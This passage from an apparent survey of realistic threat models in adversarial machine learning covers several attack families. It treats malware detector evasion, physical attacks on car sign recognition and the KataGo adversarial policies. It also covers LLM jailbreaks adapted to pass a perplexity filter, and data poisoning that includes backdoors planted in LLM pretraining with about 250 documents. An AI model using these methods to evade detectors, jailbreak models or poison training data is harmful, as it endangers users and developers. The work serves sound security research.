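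The formula does hold for a large enough secret. If the secret has K equally likely values, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I queries, where ε is the failure probability. When ε is 0.1%, this minimum exceeds the claimed bound once K is above about 2,000, and a page of hidden text has far more possible values than that. But the experiments did not test this version of the theorem. They estimated information about whether the attack succeeded, whereas I must here be information about the text itself. They also counted an extraction as successful at 80% similarity, which requires less information than exact recovery.

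An attacker seeking a harmful answer faces a different problem from one guessing a secret bit. They can usually see whether an attempt has worked, but they don't know which prompt will work. If exactly one of a million equally plausible prompts works, and a failure reveals nothing about the others, the attacker needs about 500,000 attempts on average. The filter that lets through only two messages poses the same difficulty.

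The remaining evidence is empirical. For attacks that adapted to the replies, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of I, the information per reply. The average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information per reply halves the number of queries. One of the 21 underlying regressions differed from −1 at the 5% significance level, about what chance alone would produce. Attacks that only paraphrased a request had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, as expected, because they did not use the extra information.

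The slopes provide no evidence about the factor log₂(1/ε), and they compare only four levels of disclosure. None of the adaptive attacks needed fewer queries than the formula gives, but a better attack might, because the formula is not a true minimum. A company can use the pattern to estimate how much easier these attacks become when it reveals token scores or reasoning, but not to determine how many queries are safe to allow.

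### Queries and design effort

Apart from the spam filters and language models, most of the examples above are toy geometric problems. The theorems also assume that the classifier stays the same throughout the attack, but a real service may retrain its model or block an account that sends odd inputs. Nelson and colleagues add that a real attacker may not know all the features, and must turn the chosen feature values back into a working email.

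None of the theorems puts a lower limit on the effort needed to design an attack. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker follows the best possible strategy from the start, while real attackers depend on the methods people have found. Label-only attacks on image classifiers improved between 2018 and 2019 because researchers found a better way to use the replies. Each reply still contained only a label, so the minimum number of queries had not changed. Theorems about queries don't measure the work it took to find the better method.

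## Limits on what the attacker can change

The attackers in the last two sections lacked information about the model, but most could change each input value freely within a budget. Many real attackers also face limits on what they can change, and these limits can be hard to write down.

In projected gradient descent, the projection is one line of code. For a pixel with original value x₀ and current value x, it is

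x ← min(max(x, x₀ − ε), x₀ + ε).

This works because each pixel's limits don't depend on the other pixels, so the computer can find the nearest permitted picture one pixel at a time. There is no such formula for the requirement that a program must still work. Changing one byte may do nothing or may stop the program from starting, depending on the rest of the file. There is also no formula for a sticker that still fools a camera after it is printed and when it is seen in the rain and from the side.

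### Programs that must still work

DREBIN, a malware detector for Android phones, turns each app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. It then adds up the weights of the features that are present. An attacker who knows the weights can see immediately which features would make an app look harmless. It is harder to build an app that has those features and still does its malicious job.

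*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analyses this difficulty, known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. Computing the list of features φ(z) of a program z is easy, but recovering a program from a list of features is hard, because many programs can share one list and some lists belong to no program. φ also has no derivative, so backpropagation can't carry gradients from the features back to the program. In an image classifier, differentiable operations connect the loss to the pixels, which are what the attacker edits.

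Many published attacks on malware detectors changed only the list of features extracted from a program. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls such attacks impractical because they produce adversarial features rather than adversarial malware. It adds that even if someone found a program to match the features, that program might not evade the detector.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that the designer of an attack on real objects should specify.

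| Constraint | For a malicious app | For a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Code can be added but not removed | Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
| Preserved semantics | The malicious functions still run | The picture still shows the same thing |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take it for an ordinary app | A viewer sees nothing odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The attack survives tools that strip out unused code | The attack survives compression |

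Two of these limits are hard to check. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so researchers run a set of tests instead. A person often has to judge plausibility.

The constraints also cause side effects. Suppose the attacker wants to add a call to a system function that harmless apps often use. The call needs parameters, and the code that supplies them may bring in other features. The altered program z′ then has the features

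φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where x is the original list, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the correction that a projection makes when it moves a forbidden point back into the permitted set. For a box of pixel changes, anyone can compute that correction. Here the attacker generally can't work it out in advance, because the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs. The side effects may help the attack or hinder it.

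An attack on the features is still worth computing first. If no permitted change to the list of features would fool the detector, no altered program will either. Finding a change that would fool it guarantees that an evasive program exists if the attacker can turn every permitted change into a working program. Pictures meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Programs usually don't, so the attacker has to search for an evasive program that may not exist.

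### Searching only among working programs

Pierazzi and colleagues made the search tractable by considering only working programs. They collected pieces of code from harmless apps, up to five for each of the 500 features that DREBIN most strongly associates with harmlessness. To estimate the side effects before the attack began, they put each piece into a minimal app and recorded every feature that came with it. The attack then adds pieces to a malicious app, starting with those that lower its score most, until DREBIN classifies it as harmless. The added code never runs, so the malicious functions are unaffected.

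This attacker chooses from at most 2,500 pieces, a tiny fraction of all the ways to edit an app. This limit makes the search easier because each piece has a known effect on a linear score, so the attacker can take the best ones first.

The researchers trained and tested the detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They ran the attack on 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had caught and 4,108 that Sec-SVM had caught. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Every app that the attack produced without a software error evaded its detector. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and at most about 33 minutes.

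The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed, so the rate over all attempts was lower. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector, including its weights. They installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone. This shows that the apps were not badly broken, but it does not test all their functions. Within those limits, the requirement that the app still work did little to hinder the attacker.

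Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but the apps that evaded it differed little in overall statistics from those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Counting changed features, as Sec-SVM's designers had done, therefore overstated the protection it gave. A detector in which extra features can only raise suspicion would block this attack, but Pierazzi and colleagues note that a Windows detector of this kind raised many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average.

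Later work suggests that side effects are sometimes a minor problem. In preliminary experiments with a refined version of DREBIN's features, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects did not notably weaken attacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) still describes malware as much harder to attack than images, and recommends choosing changes to the program directly, which avoids translating features back into code.

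Malware authors may not need any of these methods. The dissertation *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* found that detectors trained on the behaviour of programs in controlled test environments did poorly on behaviour recorded in realistic, uncontrolled ones. This gives malware authors an advantage before they alter anything.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

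An attacker who puts an object in front of a camera doesn't control the picture that reaches the model. Distance, angle, lighting and camera noise all change it, and adversarial examples made with standard methods often stop working after small changes like these.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the viewing conditions inside the optimisation problem. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. If x is the original, x′ the altered version and d a measure of visible difference, their method, Expectation Over Transformation, seeks to

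maximise E[log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over T. At each step the computer draws some transformations, computes the gradient through each of them and averages the results. One altered object then has to work under many conditions at once.

The formula also relaxes the hard limit on the change into a penalty, λ times the visible difference. Athalye and colleagues measured differences in a colour space designed to match human vision. Projecting onto a fixed limit in that space would be complicated, whereas a penalty only adds a term to the gradient.

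For a solid object, the transformation includes drawing the object from a random viewpoint. This step can be differentiated because, once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant. The researchers also included the colour errors of 3D printing in the transformation. They printed a turtle that Inception-v3 was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball it was meant to classify as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times.

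| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attack needed full access to the classifier, and it generally has to change the object more as the range of viewing conditions widens. The researchers could only approximate real lighting and printing, but the approximation was good enough for these two objects.

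Files sent over the internet go through transformations too. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested what JPEG compression does to black-box attacks that make a classifier label a cat as a dog. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Only 15% of the Square Attack's pictures survived, and 1% to 2% of those from two versions of another attack, SimBA. The researchers' own attack, ECLIPSE, smooths its gradient estimates to make the changes coarser. Only 19% of its pictures survived, but 89% lost less than 0.3 in confidence, against 27% for the Square Attack. ECLIPSE stops searching as soon as confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even a small loss can bring it back below that level. An attacker who expected compression could continue to a higher confidence, or average over compression as Athalye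 and colleagues averaged over viewpoints.

The attacker's images must evade detection as well as survive compression. A simple detector identified the Square Attack's images almost perfectly from their frequency patterns, but did no better than chance on ECLIPSE's.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Traffic signs became the usual test of physical attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, in a single car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results generalise. They drove four recent car models from popular US brands past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

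The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three. On the models used to design the attacks, the rebuilt versions had success rates close to or above those of the originals. The team computed each attack on two surrogate models and tried it on every stop sign or speed limit sign function the cars offered, which made 30 combinations.

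Only two combinations worked. Both were on the same car's stop sign function and succeeded in all three trials. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models, though most of those were academic models.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to sign memory, a feature that earlier researchers had not considered. Some cars remember a sign and its location until they have passed it. The researchers showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted to the missing sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

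Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A sticker that has a 90% probability of preventing detection at each chance will hide the sign all ten times with a probability of only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A false sign with just a 10% probability of being detected at each chance will get into the car's memory about 65% of the time. Real chances are not independent, but Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they recalculated earlier results. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

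But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successes were against a car that did. Commercial systems may also differ too much from the surrogate models for the attacks to transfer. With three trials per combination and four cars, the study can't separate these causes.

An attack can also fool a detector without affecting the driving system that uses it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the car.

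A newer attack did much better on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang et al. (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that people see as logos or graffiti but cars recognize as traffic signs. They designed the pictures with full access to surrogate models, then tested them on the recognition systems of two leading car brands and succeeded 97% of the time. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the newer attack makes signs appear, which is easier against a car that remembers signs it has detected. Still, the result shows that the 2024 failures did not reflect a general limit on physical attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that patches designed on two detectors worked on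 others and remained effective after being printed and photographed.

### An opponent who can only make legal moves

Strict rules do not always make an attack hard to find. In Go, a player may only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, under these rules.

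"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" contrasts its threat model with an attack that makes KataGo play poorly by inserting two bad moves into the record of a game. An attacker who could force moves on an opponent could simply make it resign.

The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its outputs, but could not see its parameters or compute gradients. This is score access with no limit on queries. The assumption is reasonable because anyone can run KataGo at home, and a real attacker could have had more access, since KataGo's parameters are public. The researchers also used older versions of the network, which KataGo's developers publish.

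The attack trains a second Go program, the adversary, through games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own moves, and when it looks ahead it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training begins against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as the adversary starts to win. Go suits this kind of search because a computer can list the legal moves, play millions of games and tell who won each one. A computer has no comparable way to list, test and judge stickers that must look innocent to a passer-by.

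The simplest adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human strength, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million.

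Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Finding the weakness took unlimited queries and years of processor time, but a person could then exploit it without either.

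KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after about 1,155 more processor-days of training, it won 47% of games against the improved program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of new adversaries trained against each defended program.

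| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new attack that did not involve rings and took 6% as much computation as the program it beat. The adversary in the third row used 26%. Another adversary used under 5% and won 81% of games against the same defence when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defences therefore increased the computation needed to win, especially against a program that examines more positions per move, but did not prevent attackers from winning.

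Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so a defence tested only against the original adversary would have looked successful.

### Text that has to pass a filter

Attacks on chatbots often add a string of nonsense to a forbidden request. A developer can block many of these attacks with a filter that rejects improbable text, so a realistic threat model might exclude them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025) turns this idea into a constraint that an attacker can check with little computation.

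They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of one trillion tokens of text and code. The estimated probability of a token w after a token v is

P(w | v) = (number of times w follows v) / (number of times v occurs),

with a small adjustment for pairs that never occur. For every stretch of eight tokens, the filter computes the perplexity, which is the geometric mean of 1/P over the seven pairs. Higher perplexity means stranger text. The filter rejects a prompt if any stretch reaches 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

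Searching under this constraint is far easier than searching for text that reads naturally to a person. Checking a candidate takes a few table lookups, so an attack that replaces tokens one at a time can discard any replacement that fails. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five published attacks to meet this constraint and tested them with 300 harmful requests on ten models from 2023 and 2024, all with downloadable parameters. The table gives the attacks' average success rates.

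| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG (uses gradients) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter cut the success of unadapted PRS and GCG to about zero. Someone who ran only those versions would have concluded that the filter defeats the strongest attack, which loses just 8% of its success when adapted. They would also have misidentified which attack works best under the filter. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST are designed to produce fluent text, so the filter hardly affects them, but adapted PRS succeeds about four times as often as the best of them.

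Results on individual models differ from these averages. On Llama2-7b, the PRS success rate fell from 82% to 63%, and in a smaller test on that model the median attack took about 50% more computation. The filter is also lenient, so text that passes it may still look strange to a reader. When the researchers tightened it to pass only 95% of ordinary text, the PRS success rate on the same model reached roughly 25% at most, but few developers could accept a filter that rejects 5% of ordinary text. Even the lenient version rejected 29% of the test requests when they were translated into German and 69% when they were translated into Finnish, because it was built from mostly English text.

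Adapting the attacks took design work. The final version of PRS came after weaker attempts and a discussion with the method's inventors. Unadapted attacks made realistic constraints look more limiting than they were, as in the experiments by Suciu and colleagues. The traffic-sign study may also overstate the effect of its constraints, since nobody had redesigned its hiding attacks for cars that keep signs in memory. Its 6.67% figure measures how well existing attacks worked on those cars, and the best attack under the same constraints could do considerably better.

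## Attacks on training data with partial access

An attacker with no access to a model may still be able to alter its training data, since many practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues get some of their data from public sources. But poisoning makes the attacker's search harder.

Suciu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker can't change the app, but can submit other files, which the detector's developers label themselves and may add to their training data. The attacker therefore needs files that shift the decision boundary past the app even when labeled correctly. The files must also cause few other errors, because a sudden drop in the detector's performance would attract attention.

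### The two-level problem

Let C be the clean training data, P the poison, t the target input and y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. The attacker's problem is to

minimise L(f(t; θ(P)), y′) over all permitted P,

where θ(P) = the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on C and P together.

The attacker solves the outer problem and the victim's training solves the inner one. Testing a candidate takes a complete training run, compared with one run of the model in the standard attack problem, because P affects the target only through the parameters that training produces. If training takes an hour and the search tries 1,000 candidates one after another, the attack takes about six weeks. The victim's training run will also start from different random values, so the poison has to work on a model that the attacker has never seen.

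Optimizing poison with gradients still takes a lot of computation. One method, unrolling, treats the whole training run as a single chain of operations and backpropagates through every step to the poison. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) report in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attack of this kind took about ten days to compute poison for a subset of MNIST.

Another method approximates the effect of training. Suppose that the loss is smooth, that the clean data give it a well-defined minimum, and that poison makes up a small share ε of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that the poison then moves the parameters by approximately

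−ε H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the poison at the clean solution and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. An attacker can use a formula like this to estimate the effect of a candidate without retraining. But H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which makes a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, and large networks seldom have such a tidy minimum. Early poisoning attacks accordingly targeted support vector machines and small neural networks.

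Later attacks on image classifiers left out the inner problem. They assumed that the victim starts from an existing network and retrains only its last layer, or changes the rest very little. Let φ(x) be the output of the earlier layers. In feature collision, the attacker starts from an ordinary picture b, say of a frog, and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term makes the network represent x almost exactly as it represents the target, say an aeroplane. The second keeps x looking like a frog, so it gets the label "frog". When the last layer learns to classify x as a frog, it will probably classify the target as a frog too. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned pictures. A linear layer that classifies all of them as frogs must also classify everything between them as a frog, including the target.

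Each step of these searches takes one forward and one backward pass, with no training. However, the attacker has to know φ, and the victim must not change it much.

### Published attacks under other training conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how much such assumptions matter. They reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 under roughly the conditions of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. The four were the two attacks above and two backdoors, which make a model misclassify any picture that carries a small patch, called the trigger. The table gives success rates in per cent over 100 trials. A dash means the baseline already met the condition.

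| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, with random flips and crops of training pictures | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 network | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Victim's network first trained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker computes the poison on a different architecture | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |

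(The paper gives both figures for the convex polytope attack in the second row.)

Random flips and crops reduced the success of every attack. Like the other conditions, they are not a defence, and they were already routine in training image classifiers. The attacks also depended on the exact picture of the target. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored that picture, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted a camera to miss their car. The convex polytope attack, however, did better when the victim's network had first trained on other data.

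Attack success depended on the size of the dataset even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone is a poor measure of an attacker's budget.

Part of the drop in success came from using attacks outside the conditions they were designed for. The researchers also tested Witches' Brew, an attack designed for victims who train a network from scratch. With 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, it succeeded 45% of the time when the victim used the attacker's architecture, and 25% and 8% of the time on two others. The other five attacks each averaged less than 3% in that test. Computing the poison on several architectures at once also helped. It raised the success of feature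 collision from 17% to 69% when the victim retrained only the last layer of an unfamiliar network, although the attacker had to poison a tenth of the data. An outsider might struggle to place that many pictures. When the researchers searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

### How many devices an attacker can control

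In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their data to a central server. In each round the server sends the current model to a small sample of devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attackers who want to reduce the overall accuracy of a model trained by federated learning. A data-poisoning attacker can alter only the data on the devices they control, while a model-poisoning attacker breaks into devices and can send the server any update. Earlier papers had assumed that attackers control 20% to 50% of the devices in systems of 50 to 100 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% plausible for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, in systems with thousands to billions of devices.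 They based these limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised devices.

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the paper's price of $25 per phone, those would cost more than $6 billion, while enough phones to control 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. Renting or building a network of hacked phones might be cheaper, but the attacker would have to escape detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an attacker could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of the installations, but would probably control the server too and wouldn't need to poison anything.

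The researchers designed stronger attacks than earlier ones, and for data poisoning they replaced the two-level optimization problem with the simple rule of giving wrong labels to a large amount of data. Previous work had argued that a single compromised device could ruin training if the server simply averages the updates. At plausible shares of compromised devices, the researchers found that data poisoning reduced accuracy on three datasets by between 0.1 and about 5 percentage points, and model poisoning by between 2 and 10. (The paper gives two sets of figures for one dataset, which widens both ranges.) When the server also limited the size of each update, a low-overhead precaution, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point.

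The attacks did little damage mainly because the server rarely picked a compromised device. If it samples 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices are compromised, about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. If 20% are compromised, nearly every round does. But a real server may sample as many as 5,000 devices per round, and then about 39% of rounds would include a compromised device even at the 0.01% rate. The researchers also measured damage by the model's best accuracy during training, which ignores any later damage. The results for plain averaging may therefore understate the risk. The results for limited updates are more convincing, because those attacks did little damage even when 1% of devices were compromised.

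### Buying and editing web data

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a low-budget outsider could do so.

The first method, split-view poisoning, exploits how publishers distribute large image datasets. For storage, privacy and copyright reasons, they release a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any dataset in the study, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. The researchers monitored domains they had bought and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

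This attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers looked for buyable pictures whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 of these in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

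The second method, frontrunning, involves making malicious edits to Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into a snapshot. Many AI developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, going through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about half an hour in most cases. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot. From past editing records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep the real figure lower.

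They found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. One domain in the older of the two datasets they checked matched the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. After they reported the problem, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let users check that an image has not changed. The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

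### A fixed number of documents

Language models train on so much text that even a small percentage of it is many documents. Earlier work had implanted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the size of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

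The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200; a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed does depend on other details of training, and a lower learning rate, for example, raised it from 20 to 90.

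If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attack gets harder as the dataset grows. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. A few large publishers or someone inside the company might be able to supply that many. If the attacker needs only 250 documents, one person with a few websites might manage it, and a larger dataset helps the attacker because it draws on more places to put them.

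The poisoned share of the training data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues trained models on text with different shares of random poison and found that the loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. This attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows, just as Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacker needs to control more devices as the network grows. Estimates of the threat from poisoning therefore depend heavily on the attacker's goal.

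The 250 documents also have to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements would not work, because their content doesn't appear in the plain text.

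Combining the two studies probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the effect of 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another.

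Later training may also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, which cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On another model, similar training reduced it almost to zero. Graf and colleagues planted claims in the training data of small models, then trained the models to follow instructions. About 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Other researchers have found that backdoors last longer in larger models, though they didn't implant those backdoors during the initial training. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can put a lasting backdoor into a finished commercial model.

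### Why a simple trigger needs no search

Souly and colleagues did not optimise their poisoned documents. Training on such a document makes

−log P(gibberish | ordinary text, trigger)

smaller, because language models learn by raising the probability of the text they see. The attacker wants the same quantity to be small when the trigger follows new text. The victim's training therefore does the attacker's optimisation, and the attacker only needs the model to generalise from the examples to other prompts.

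When an attacker targets an unaltered picture, the poison has to outweigh correctly labelled pictures that resemble the target, because these push the model towards the right answer. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so the clean data does little to counteract the poison. This may partly explain why adding clean data made so little difference. Another possible reason, suggested by Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

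The simple attack requires access that other attackers may lack. The attacker writes whole documents, including the output they want, and someone must later put the trigger into a prompt. The person trying to get a competitor's app blocked can't choose the output, because the developers assign the labels, and can't insert a trigger, because the competitor controls the app.

Documents that spell out the bad behaviour are also easier for a filter to catch. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and others that uses gradients to teach a model a response that never appears in its training data. To hide the behaviour this way, an attacker has to go back to optimisation and needs a model to compute the gradients on.

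## Language models, where full access helps less than expected

An attacker who knows the parameters of an undefended image classifier can nearly always fool it within a few hundred steps. The argument that realism conflicts with tractability relies on cases like this, in which access provides gradients that make the search easy. With language models, however, attackers with full access have sometimes done worse than attackers who can only read the replies.

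### Why gradients are a poor guide to text

A language model begins by replacing each input token (a word or piece of a word) with a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The rest of the computation is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for those numbers. But the attacker can only submit tokens, and each token has one fixed vector, so a small step along the gradient produces a vector that matches no token.

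The attacker has to jump from the vector e of one token to the vector e′ of another. If g is the gradient at that position, the loss changes by approximately

g · (e′ − e).

The same linear approximation works well for images, where an attack needs to change each pixel by at most a few levels. It is much less reliable for text, because replacing one token with another is a big change. Nasr and colleagues point out that even a slight change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

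The best-known gradient method for text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the approximation only to choose which changes to try. It adds a short suffix of tokens to the attacker's request. At each step, it computes the gradient at every position in the suffix, picks a batch of promising single-token replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Nasr and colleagues report 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 in all, for a suffix of only 20 tokens. White-box attacks on images generally need fewer than 1,000 gradient computations.

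All this work covers very little of the search space. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token of a 20-token suffix, and each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of them. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

### Searching without the gradient

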